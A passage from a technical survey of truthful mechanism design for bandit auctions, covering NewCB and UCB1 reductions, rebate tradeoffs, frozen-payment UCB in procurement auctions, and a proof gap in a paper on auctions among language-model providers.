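To prove this, Babaioff and colleagues list click outcomes by showing instead of by round, so the nth entry for an ad records whether it gets a click the nth time it appears. They then compare a low bid and a high bid by agent 1, with this list fixed. Suppose her ad has appeared equally often under both bids after some round. The other ads have also appeared equally often, because her bid does not affect how they rank against one another. The click records are therefore identical, and the high bid only raises her index, so if her ad is shown next under the low bid, it is also shown next under the high bid. Her ad therefore always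 appears at least as often under the high bid, and gets at least as many clicks.

NewCB is a deterministic rule designed for a mechanism that is truthful for every click realization. The agents take turns, and the rule keeps a confidence interval for each agent's bid times her CTR.

- On a remaining agent's turn, NewCB shows her ad and records whether it gets a click.
- It drops an agent for good once the top of her interval is below the bottom of another agent's.
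- On a dropped agent's turn, it shows the first remaining ad in a preset order and discards the result.

This is much like Gonen and Pavlov's auction, which also drops weak ads in stages. Because NewCB discards the extra results, the bids don't affect how much data it has on a remaining ad by a given round. If agent i raises her bid, her interval moves up, so NewCB drops her no sooner and drops her rivals no later. She keeps all her own turns. If she was first in the preset order on a dropped agent's turn, she still is, because her higher bid doesn't bring any rival back. NewCB is therefore pointwise monotone, which is stronger than the reduction requires.

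With η = 1/T, both rules give truthful mechanisms with worst-case regret of order √(kT log T) and regret of order (k/δ) log T on δ-gap instances. UCB1 has the same rates with honest agents. The mechanism based on NewCB is truthful for every click realization, while the one based on UCB1 is truthful only when one also averages over clicks.

Despite its better rate, NewCB can have higher regret in practice. Suppose two agents each value a click at 1 and their ads have CTRs of 0.5 and 0.4. Over a million rounds, NewCB would show ad 2 about 44,000 times before dropping it, because its confidence intervals are wide, and would lose about 4,400. Round-robin exploration for 10,000 rounds would lose about 500. Over a billion rounds, NewCB would lose about 6,600, while round-robin exploration, lengthened in proportion to T^{2/3}, would lose about 50,000.

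### Missing information is the main obstacle

NewCB, the deterministic rule mentioned earlier, would need no coin flips if the seller could see the full table of clicks. The T^{2/3} rate therefore arises because the seller lacks information needed to compute payments, not because clicks must never fall as a bid rises.

Babaioff and colleagues compare deterministic and randomized mechanisms on the same problem, with two agents and a largest possible value, v_max, that the mechanism does not know in advance. This prevents a deterministic mechanism from avoiding the lower bound by using a bid threshold above v_max. If a deterministic mechanism is truthful for every click realization and its regret is of order v_max T^γ, up to logarithms, for every v_max, then γ must be at least 2/3. A randomized mechanism can achieve γ = 1/2 by dividing all bids by the highest one and then applying the reduction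 to NewCB.

The same kind of information can be missing even without learning over time. *Single-Call Mechanisms* (Wilkens and Sivan, 2012) considers a single auction for several slots in which the seller's estimates of the CTRs may be wrong. VCG prices depend on how many clicks ads would have received in other slots, so errors in the estimates can make the prices wrong even if every ad is in the right slot. The reduction needs only the clicks that occur, so it can make this auction truthful on average too.

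### Rare but enormous payments

A smaller η reduces regret but increases rebates. The average modified bid is 1 − η/(2 − η) times the original, so lowering bids increases regret by at most about η/2 of the best possible welfare. In the auction with CTRs of 0.5 and 0.4, the best ad produces 500,000 clicks over a million rounds. Agent 1 can still win if its lowered bid is above 0.8.

| η | Most that lowering bids adds to regret | Payment to agent 1 if she gets 500,000 clicks with a lowered bid | Chance that her bid is lowered but stays above 0.8 |
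|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26,300 | 4.5 million | 1 in 55 |
| 0.001 | 250 | 500 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.25 | 500 billion | 1 in 5 million |

If a click is worth $1 and η is 1/T, the seller might have to pay agent 1 about $500 billion. A seller who cares only about the worst-case rate can use a larger η, of order 1/√T (the middle row). Keeping regret logarithmic on easy instances requires η of order (log T)/T or smaller. Babaioff and colleagues suggest that a seller could reduce the risk by running many independent auctions, but with η = 1/T she would need many millions.

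Agents must also be neutral toward this risk. If η is one in a million, an honest agent 1 almost always pays her full value for every click and gains nothing. If she instead bids 0.85 under the version of UCB1 from the previous section, she gets about 487,500 clicks and almost always gains about 73,000. Honesty is still better on average, but by less than 2,000, and she sees that benefit only if she receives one of the enormous payments. An agent who is slightly risk-averse, or who doubts that the seller could pay, would underbid. The auction would then work much like Overture's, in which advertisers paid their own bids.

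### Whether smaller rebates are possible

Wilkens and Sivan prove that this tradeoff is optimal among all procedures that can turn any bounded, monotone allocation rule into a mechanism that is truthful in expectation while running the rule only once. They measure each payment as a multiple of the agent's bid times her clicks. In the reduction above, this multiple is 1 with probability 1 − η and −(1/η − 1) with probability η, so its variance is (1 − η)/η.

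With k agents, the reduction leaves every bid unchanged with probability (1 − η)^k. If this probability is above 1/e, no procedure that leaves all bids unchanged at least as often has a lower variance or a smaller maximum payment. The same is true if the procedure must instead guarantee a fraction (1 − η)^k of the original rule's welfare or revenue.

The result for the maximum payment has a short explanation. Let r be the largest payment to an agent, as a multiple of her bid times her clicks. For any group of agents, let π be the probability that the procedure keeps the bids of exactly those agents and lowers the rest. Wilkens and Sivan show that adding one agent to the group can multiply π by at most r, because rarer changes to her bid would require larger rebates. So if the procedure keeps all k bids with probability α, it lowers the bids of any particular set of j agents with probability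 at least α/r^j. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so

α(1 + 1/r)^k ≤ 1.

With two agents and r = 9, α can be at most 0.81. The reduction achieves this with η = 0.1.

The theorem leaves open whether a bandit mechanism needs such large rebates. The welfare version of the proof uses an allocation rule that produces value at the submitted bids but none if any bid is lower. NewCB is much less sensitive to bids, because a slightly lower bid usually has little effect on which ads it shows. A procedure designed for NewCB might therefore work with smaller rebates, as might a mechanism that doesn't start from an existing allocation rule.

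In the 2015 version of their paper, Babaioff and colleagues conjecture that their tradeoff is also optimal for bandit mechanisms. They ask how much welfare a mechanism must lose if it can never pay an agent. Mechanisms with round-robin exploration never pay agents, so the necessary loss is at most order T^{2/3}, up to logarithmic factors, and it can't be below order √T.

### An earlier construction using polynomials

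Before the reduction, Babaioff and colleagues had another way to get truthfulness on average over clicks and coin flips. It works for any allocation rule, including UCB1, under which an agent's average clicks never fall as her bid rises. The mechanism usually runs the rule and charges nothing. With a small probability, it instead shows a random ad in every round and collects all the payments that the rule would have required on average.

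This is possible because the correct average payment is a polynomial in the CTRs. In the two-round example, agent 1's average payment at a bid of 2 is

1.5μ_1 + 0.5μ_1μ_2.

The seller does not know the CTRs, but she can find events whose probabilities are proportional to each term. When she shows ads at random, round 1 shows ad 1 and gets a click with probability μ_1/2. The probability that this happens and round 2 then shows ad 2 and gets a click is μ_1μ_2/4. If she shows ads at random in 1% of auctions, she can charge 297 to agent 1 when the first event occurs and a further 198 when the second does. The average payment is then 0.99 times the polynomial, which is the correct amount because she runs the original rule in 99% of auctions.

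These charges are far above what the clicks are worth to agent 1, so an honest agent can lose a lot. In general, the polynomial can have degree T, and a charge can be as high as b_i(4k)^T. With two agents and ten rounds, that is about a billion times the bid. The later reduction also produces very large payments, but they go to the agents, and no agent pays more than her bid for a click.

Requiring truthfulness only on average over clicks also helps when advertisers have several ads with different values per click. In that setting, requiring truthfulness for every click realization essentially prevents the mechanism from using the bids. Babaioff and colleagues (2013) construct a mechanism that is truthful on average over clicks and the mechanism's coin flips. With a single advertiser, it does better than choosing an ad at random if her ads differ enough in value per showing.

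### Deterministic mechanisms that average over clicks

Both constructions use coin flips, even when the allocation rule is deterministic. In May 2013, Babaioff and colleagues left open whether a deterministic mechanism could have regret of order √T if honesty only had to be optimal on average over clicks. UCB1 is a deterministic rule with the required monotonicity, but it is unclear whether there are deterministic payments for it that use only the observed clicks.

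The proof of the T^{2/3} lower bound does not carry over, because it compares the payments for two particular click realizations, and a mechanism that is truthful only on average can charge the wrong amount in one realization and make up for it in another. Clicks might also replace the coins. If an ad appears twice, a click followed by no click is as likely as no click followed by a click, whatever the ad's CTR. A mechanism could use such pairs from bid-independent rounds as fair coin flips, although it would need another method for ads that visitors almost always or almost never click on.

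### Clicks chosen by an adversary

The low-regret results so far depend on fixed CTRs. In the adversarial version of the problem, an opponent sets every click in the table before the auction starts. Regret is then the welfare lost compared with always showing the one ad that would have produced the most value over the table.

A mechanism based on NewCB is still truthful in this setting, because its guarantee holds for every click realization. But its regret can be proportional to T, because the opponent can give an ad no clicks until NewCB drops it and then a click in every later round.

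Babaioff and colleagues' original paper gives a mechanism for this problem. The mechanism divides the auction into phases and, in each phase, tests every ad once in a randomly chosen round. An ad's weight increases when it gets a click in a test, and increases more if its owner bid more. In all other rounds, the mechanism chooses an ad with probability proportional to its weight and ignores any clicks. With two agents and a million rounds, there are about 5,600 phases of about 180 rounds, so the mechanism uses about 11,200 rounds for tests.

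Because the mechanism learns only from the tests, the seller can calculate the probability γ_i(x) of showing ad i in a given round if its owner had bid x. Tests are free, and in other rounds the price per click is

b_i − (1/γ_i(b_i)) ∫₀^{b_i} γ_i(x) dx.

For example, if an agent bids 1, her ad appears with probability 0.6, and the average of that probability over all lower bids is 0.5, she pays about 0.17 per click. The price is always between zero and her bid. For every click realization, the mechanism is truthful in expectation over its own random choices.

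Its regret is of order (k log k)^{1/3}T^{2/3}, whereas the best ordinary algorithms achieve order √(kT) against the same opponent. The reduction would close this gap if any algorithm with regret of order √(kT) had the required monotonicity. The 2015 version of Babaioff and colleagues' later paper still lists the best possible rate as an open question.

### What a known prior allows

If the seller has a prior over the CTRs, she can use VCG without the reduction. She treats each possible plan for showing ads and learning from clicks as an outcome, and chooses the plan with the highest expected welfare given the bids. She computes the expectations in the VCG prices from the prior, so no payment depends on an unseen click. Babaioff and colleagues point out that without a prior, the plan with the highest expected welfare is not well defined.

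Suppose there are two rounds and both agents value a click at 1. Ad 1 has a known CTR of 1/2. Ad 2's CTR is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The best plan is to show ad 2 first, then show it again if it got a click and switch to ad 1 otherwise. This gives 1.25 clicks on average, compared with 1 from always showing ad 1.

Without agent 2, agent 1 would get one click on average. Under the best plan she gets 0.25, so agent 2 pays 0.75. Agent 2 gets one click on average, for a net gain of 0.25. Agent 1 pays nothing, because agent 2 would get one click on average even without her.

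The chosen plan has the lowest possible average regret for the prior. This regret is at most 14√(kT) when values are at most 1, by Bubeck and Liu's result for Thompson sampling, and it can be much lower for a fixed prior.

Bergemann and Välimäki's *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (2010) and Athey and Segal's *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (2013) deal with a harder problem, in which agents receive new private information as the auction proceeds. Their mechanisms must give agents a reason to keep reporting honestly and to stay in the auction. In the bandit model, agents know their values from the start, so this difficulty does not arise.

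When a mechanism relies on a prior, honesty is optimal only for agents whose beliefs match that prior. In the example, suppose the seller collects the 0.75 as a fixed charge and agent 2 knows that nobody will click on her ad. If she bid honestly, she would pay 0.75 and get no clicks, so she should bid zero. Now suppose she knows that every visitor will click, but she values a click at only 0.5. An honest bid would win her no rounds, while a bid of 1 would get her two clicks, worth a total of 1 to her, for 0.75.

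## How much incentive to lie does faster learning create?

The randomized mechanisms of the previous section achieve √T regret but rely on rare, enormous payments. Another option is to keep payments moderate and accept that agents can gain a little by lying. *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* analyzes this tradeoff for mechanisms that stop updating their prices early. For these mechanisms, cutting regret from order T^{2/3} to order √T can let an agent gain as much as order T^{3/4} by lying.

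### Buying instead of selling

In this model the platform is a buyer. It might be a grid operator, for example, that pays one of several producers for backup power, and each producer's output may depend on the weather. There are k producers and g contexts, such as types of weather. In each round the platform sees the context, buys from one producer or from nobody, and observes the value of what it bought, a number between 0 and 1.

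The platform has to learn μ_{i,x}, the average value producer i delivers in context x. The producer's cost per sale, c_i, is private and also between 0 and 1. Before the first round, the producer reports a cost, b_i, called its ask. The surplus from a purchase is μ_{i,x} − c_i, and regret is the expected surplus lost relative to a platform that knows all the values and costs.

If the platform knew the values, it could run a second-price auction in reverse. It would buy from the producer with the largest μ_{i,x} − b_i, or from nobody if all of these were negative, and pay the highest ask with which that producer would still have won. The paper's simulations use these numbers:

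| | Cost | Value in context 1 | Value in context 2 | Value in context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer 1 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Producer 2 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Producer 3 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

In context 1, producer 2 offers a surplus of 0.73 and producer 1 comes next with 0.30. Producer 2 would have won with any ask below 0.60, so the platform pays it 0.60.

Explore-then-commit works as in the advertising auction, except that the platform pays 1 for each purchase during the M exploration rounds, which covers any possible cost. Honesty is again exactly optimal. If every context comes up often enough during exploration, regret is of order (kg)^{1/3}T^{2/3} up to logarithms, because the platform has kg values to learn.

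### Freezing only the prices

The paper's alternative, frozen-payment UCB, also starts with M rounds that ignore the asks, and calculates all its prices from those rounds. But it keeps updating the estimates it uses to choose producers. In each later round it adds a margin of error to each producer's average value so far, subtracts the ask, and buys from the producer with the highest result, or from nobody if every result is negative. M can now be much smaller, of order √(kgT). With honest asks, regret is then also of order √(kgT) up to logarithmic factors, as for UCB without strategic agents.

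A producer's ask doesn't affect its own price, but it does affect how often the platform buys from that producer, and therefore what the platform learns and whom it chooses later. Under explore-then-commit, a producer wins exactly when its ask is below its price, because the platform uses the same estimates to choose producers and set prices. Under frozen-payment UCB, this rule can stop holding over time, so a producer may lose with an ask below its price or win with one above it.

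Suppose there is one producer, one context, a million rounds and M = 1,000. The producer's true value is 0.50 and its cost is 0.51, so the platform should not buy. By chance, the value averages 0.52 during exploration, and this becomes the frozen price. If the producer asks 0.51, UCB stops buying once its margin of error falls to 0.01, after about 290,000 purchases, and the producer earns about 2,900. If it asks 0, UCB buys in every remaining round and the producer earns about 10,000.

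Explore-then-commit would never have learned that 0.52 was too high. It would therefore also have bought in every remaining round, but at the honest ask, so the producer would have had no reason to lie.

The frozen price can also be too low. If the producer's value is 0.50, its cost is 0.49 and its frozen price is 0.48, an honest producer sells in nearly every round and loses 0.01 each time. It would do better to ask 1 and sell nothing. Frozen-payment UCB therefore can't guarantee that honest producers avoid losses, whereas explore-then-commit can.

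### How large the gain can be

To limit the gain from lying, the paper compares a producer's profit after exploration with what it would earn if the platform knew every value. Let η be the largest error in the producer's frozen prices. Even if a liar could sell exactly when its price exceeded its cost, it would earn at most η per round more than in the comparison case. An honest producer earns at most η per round less, plus a loss of at most 1 in each round in which UCB makes the wrong choice. If Z is the expected number of those rounds, lying gains at most

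2(T − M)η + Z.

For fixed k and g, η is of order 1/√M up to logarithmic factors. When M is near √T, η is about T^{−1/4} and the first term is about T^{3/4}.

The bound on Z assumes that when producer i is honest, the best choice in every context beats every other choice, including buying nothing, by a margin of at least ρ. UCB then makes at most order kg/ρ² wrong choices, up to logarithmic factors. If ρ is at least about T^{−3/8}, Z is also at most about T^{3/4}. The total gain from lying is then at most about T^{3/4}, or T^{−1/4} per round.

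The required margin shrinks as T grows, so the assumption rules out fewer problems in longer auctions. If values and costs come from a smooth distribution, the probability of violating the assumption is at most proportional to the margin. This bound is of little use at moderate T. With three producers, three contexts and a million rounds, the required margin is about 0.07 times an unspecified constant. Even if that constant and the density of near-ties are both 1, the paper's bound on the probability of a violation exceeds 1.

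Without constants and logarithms, the rates compare as follows.

| Rounds T | Regret with honest asks, √T | Total gain from lying, T^{3/4} | Gain per round, T^{−1/4} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 0.032 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 31,600 | 5,600,000 | 0.0056 |

Cutting the gain per round to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. The √T regret bound also assumes honest asks, and the paper proves no regret bound for the case where producers lie.

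### Why frozen prices force a tradeoff

The paper also proves that no other mechanism with frozen prices can do much better. In a case with one producer, one context and a value μ near 1/2, the correct price is μ, because the platform should buy exactly when the cost is below μ. But after M tests, the frozen price p typically differs from μ by about 1/√M.

Now consider two possible costs, μ − d and μ + d, where d is a small multiple of 1/√M. If p is above μ + d, a producer with the higher cost profits from every sale, so it would like to ask μ − d and sell more. If p is below μ − d, a producer with the lower cost loses money on every sale, so it would like to ask μ + d and sell less. Let D be the number of extra purchases the mechanism makes after exploration when the ask is μ − d instead of μ + d. In either case, the gain from lying is

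(|p − μ| − d) · D.

The mechanism could remove this gain by making D zero, but it would then ignore a difference in cost that should determine whether it buys. A missed purchase at the lower cost loses d, and so does a purchase at the higher cost. The regrets for the two costs therefore add up to

d · (T − M − D).

With constant probability, |p − μ| − d is also of order 1/√M. The gain from lying and the two regrets must then sum to at least order (T − M)/√M, whatever D is.

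Exploration has a separate cost. Suppose the producer's value is 1/2 and its cost is either 0 or 1. A round that ignores the ask has the same chance of a purchase in both cases, but buying is right in one and wrong in the other, and each mistake loses 1/2. For one of the two costs, M such rounds lose at least M/4 on average. Let ε be the largest gain from lying and R the worst-case regret. Combining the two arguments gives

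ε + C·R ≥ c · [M + (T − M)/√M]

for some positive constants C and c.

The right-hand side is smallest when M is of order T^{2/3}, where it is also of order T^{2/3}. For a million rounds, the expression in brackets is about 32,600 when M = 1,000, 19,900 when M = 10,000 and 102,800 when M = 100,000. A mechanism with regret of order √T can explore for at most order √T rounds, so ε must be at least of order T^{3/4}. The costs in this argument are then about T^{−1/4} from the threshold, which for large T is more than the margin assumption requires. The upper and lower bounds on the gain therefore match, up to logarithms.

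Explore-then-commit achieves the minimum with ε = 0 and regret of order T^{2/3}. Frozen-payment UCB with M near T^{2/3} has the same regret rate, but the paper's bound on the gain from lying is of order T^{2/3} rather than zero. On these rates, frozen-payment UCB has no advantage over explore-then-commit.

In the lower bound, ε is the gain to a producer that sees the exploration results before choosing its ask, but in the mechanism, producers submit their asks first. In the one-producer example, the frozen price is right on average, so a producer that asks first can't tell whether to ask 0 or 1. The T^{3/4} upper bound covers both cases, but the paper has no matching lower bound for producers that ask first.

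The tradeoff also applies only to mechanisms with frozen prices. The random bid changes described in the previous section avoid it, and a deterministic mechanism that kept updating its prices might too. The paper calls designing such payment rules an important next step.

### An experiment with three producers

The simulations use the three producers in the first table. The contexts occur with probabilities 0.31, 0.37 and 0.32. Explore-then-commit tests for (kg)^{1/3}T^{2/3} rounds, and frozen-payment UCB tests for √T rounds. The table gives average regret over 40 runs, with standard errors in parentheses.

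| Rounds T | Frozen-payment UCB, honest asks | Frozen-payment UCB, strategic asks | Explore-then-commit, honest asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 370.3 (2.1) | 804.6 (324.4) | 711.6 (1.6) |
| 100,000 | 412.2 (1.9) | 650.6 (226.0) | 1,123.0 (2.0) |
| 200,000 | 451.1 (2.3) | 454.7 (2.7) | 1,786.4 (2.5) |
| 500,000 | 499.5 (3.3) | 502.0 (3.4) | 3,288.6 (2.4) |
| 1,000,000 | 528.3 (3.3) | 531.1 (3.5) | 5,235.3 (4.5) |

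Between the first row and the last, explore-then-commit's regret grows by a factor of 7.4, the same as T^{2/3}. Almost all of the regret comes from exploration. Choosing producers at random loses about 0.25 per round in this problem, and over a million rounds the mechanism explores for about 20,800.

With honest asks, the regret of frozen-payment UCB grows by a factor of only 1.4, while √T grows by a factor of 4.5. Growth over this range is closer to logarithmic, although the paper describes it as near √T. The problem is easy because the best producer leads by at least 0.25 in every context. The 1,000 exploration rounds test each producer only about 110 times per context. Over a million rounds, UCB would test each inferior producer roughly 130 to 500 times per context anyway, so the exploration rounds add almost no regret. The experiment therefore doesn't test the worst-case rates.

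A computer search chose the strategic asks from the true costs and a grid from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At 50,000 rounds, these asks more than double average regret and make it higher than explore-then-commit's. From 200,000 rounds on, they raise it by less than 1%.

The large standard errors in the first two rows suggest that a few runs lost much more while most barely changed. At 100,000 rounds, for example, a single run in which the second-best producer won context 2 throughout would lose about 9,250. Averaged over 40 runs, this is about 231, nearly the whole increase.

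The search could tailor the asks to each simulated run, whereas real producers must choose them before seeing any outcomes. But the grid is coarse, and the asks may not form an equilibrium. The simulation also replaces every outcome after exploration with its average, which removes later noise. Most importantly, the table reports regret, not producers' gains, so it does not test the T^{3/4} bound.

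### Are small gains from lying acceptable?

This question is older than the T^{2/3} lower bound. *Dynamic Cost-Per-Action Mechanisms and Applications to Online Advertising* (Nazerzadeh, Saberi and Vohra, 2007) studies advertisers who pay only when a visitor takes an action such as buying a product. The search engine can't see the purchase, so it relies on the advertiser to report what each showing of the ad was worth.

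Their mechanism sometimes gives the slot to a random advertiser for free, and otherwise gives it to the advertiser with the highest estimated value. Whenever an advertiser wins again, the mechanism uses its latest estimates to recalculate what she should have paid for her earlier wins, and charges her the difference.

The mechanism is asymptotically truthful, which means that if the other advertisers are honest, the most an advertiser can gain by lying becomes a negligible fraction of her honest profit as T grows. The proof shows that the gain from lying is at most on the order of the total estimation error, and that an honest advertiser earns at least roughly her share of the value of the free slots.

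Suppose values come from a fixed distribution and the mechanism explores in round t with probability of order t^{−a}, up to logarithms. The estimation errors then add up to order T^{(1+a)/2}, and the free slots are worth order T^{1−a}. The free slots can outweigh the errors only if a is at most 1/3. Exploration therefore again takes at least order T^{2/3} rounds, here because honest advertisers must earn enough to make the gain from lying comparatively small.

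At a = 1/3, the guaranteed ratio of the gain to honest profit shrinks only logarithmically, as (log T)^{−4/3}, so it falls by a factor of only about 1.7 between a million rounds and a billion. With three advertisers, the mechanism would still give away the slot about 99% of the time at round one million and 17% of the time at round one billion.

Babaioff and colleagues object that a rational agent may lie, perhaps by a lot, even if the gain is small. The one-producer example supports this, since the producer gained only about 0.007 per round by asking 0 when its cost was 0.51. They also point out that if honesty is not an equilibrium, an agent may expect others to lie, which can strengthen her reasons for lying. The outcome could then be unpredictable and far from efficient.

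This second objection is weaker against frozen-payment UCB. The guarantee of Nazerzadeh and colleagues assumes that the other agents are honest, but the T^{3/4} bound holds for any fixed asks by the others that satisfy the margin assumption. So even if the others lie, a producer's possible gain stays within that bound unless the others' asks create a near-tie.

Babaioff and colleagues accept that approximate truthfulness is enough when agents would lie only for a significant gain. Whether the gain is significant depends on T and on what honest agents earn. In the simulated problem, producer 2 would earn about 0.13 per round by being honest if the platform knew all the values. At a million rounds, the bound on the gain from lying, ignoring constants, is 0.032 per round, about a quarter of that. A gain of this size would be worth looking for, but to find it a producer would need to predict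 errors in prices the platform has not yet calculated, which is difficult when the platform collects asks first.

### A gap in a proof about language-model providers

Patra, Damle and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Reverse Auctions for Adaptive Selection via Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits*, aim for √T regret while keeping truthfulness in expectation. In their model, language model providers state what they would charge to answer queries, and the platform learns which model is best for which kind of query. The paper adapts the random bid changes of the previous section to an auction in which the platform is the buyer, so the mechanism occasionally raises a provider's stated price and pays that provider extra for any sales. The √T bound is not a bound on lost welfare, because it measures regret using "virtual costs", which add to each provider's cost an allowance for the profit it can make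 from private information.

The construction is truthful only if a provider never loses sales by lowering its ask. In a footnote, *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* identifies two problems with the proof of this property.

The proof assumes that asks do not affect the platform's estimates, because providers take turns being tested. But the platform skips any provider it has ruled out for the current query, and which providers it rules out depends on the asks. NewCB, from the previous section, also rules out agents based on bids, but it never brings them back. The algorithm of Patra and colleagues starts again with every provider for each new query, so a provider can return after the platform has collected less data about it than it would have under different asks.

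The proof also assumes that when one provider lowers its ask, every provider still in contention stays in contention. This assumption can fail. Suppose the algorithm drops any provider that scores more than 0.5 below the leader, and two providers score 0.6 and 0.2. Both stay, because the gap is 0.4. If the leader lowers its ask and its score rises to 0.8, the gap grows to 0.6 and the algorithm drops the other provider.

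These problems leave exact truthfulness unproved, although the algorithm could still be approximately truthful. The simulations don't test this, because they draw bids from fixed distributions without checking whether a provider could gain by changing its bid.

In *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026) name both papers among the closest to their own, but their comparison does not mention the gap. Their platform also buys answers from language-model providers, but it updates its prices throughout, so the tradeoff for frozen prices doesn't apply. Providers learn their own costs by serving queries and submit a new bid each round. The incentive analysis assumes they don't know the number of queries or one another's costs. With high probability, all but a vanishing fraction of queries go to the cheapest provider that meets a quality threshold.

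### √T regret when everybody reports

*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) also combines truthfulness with √T regret, but for a different problem. An organization pays N people to label images and usually can't check the answers. Everyone labels every image, and regret is the amount paid beyond the cost of their effort. The mechanism is truthful with high probability, and its regret is of order N√T up to logarithmic factors, which matches a lower bound.

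The mechanism pays people for agreeing with each other. Suppose two people distinguish cats from tigers with 90% accuracy, both animals are equally common, and looking at an image takes effort that each person values at 0.1. If both look and report honestly, they agree 82% of the time. Paying each of them 5/32 when they agree and charging each 5/32 when they disagree gives an average payment of exactly 0.1. But if their accuracy is really 80%, they agree only 68% of the time and earn about 0.056 on average, so the work is no longer worth doing.

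To prevent this, the organization pays extra when it is unsure how accurate people are. The extra payment is proportional to the error in its estimates, which is of order 1/√t after t rounds, so the extra payments over T rounds add up to order √T.

This calculation works because the organization learns about everybody in every round, so it never has to give up a good choice to test a worse one, and nobody can influence whom it observes. The calculation also assumes that the organization gets correct labels from an outside source for a short initial period and that people care only about their pay in the current round. A bandit mechanism has none of these advantages. Devanur and Kakade's lower bound showed that, in the advertising auction, truthfulness with high probability would not be enough for √T revenue regret.
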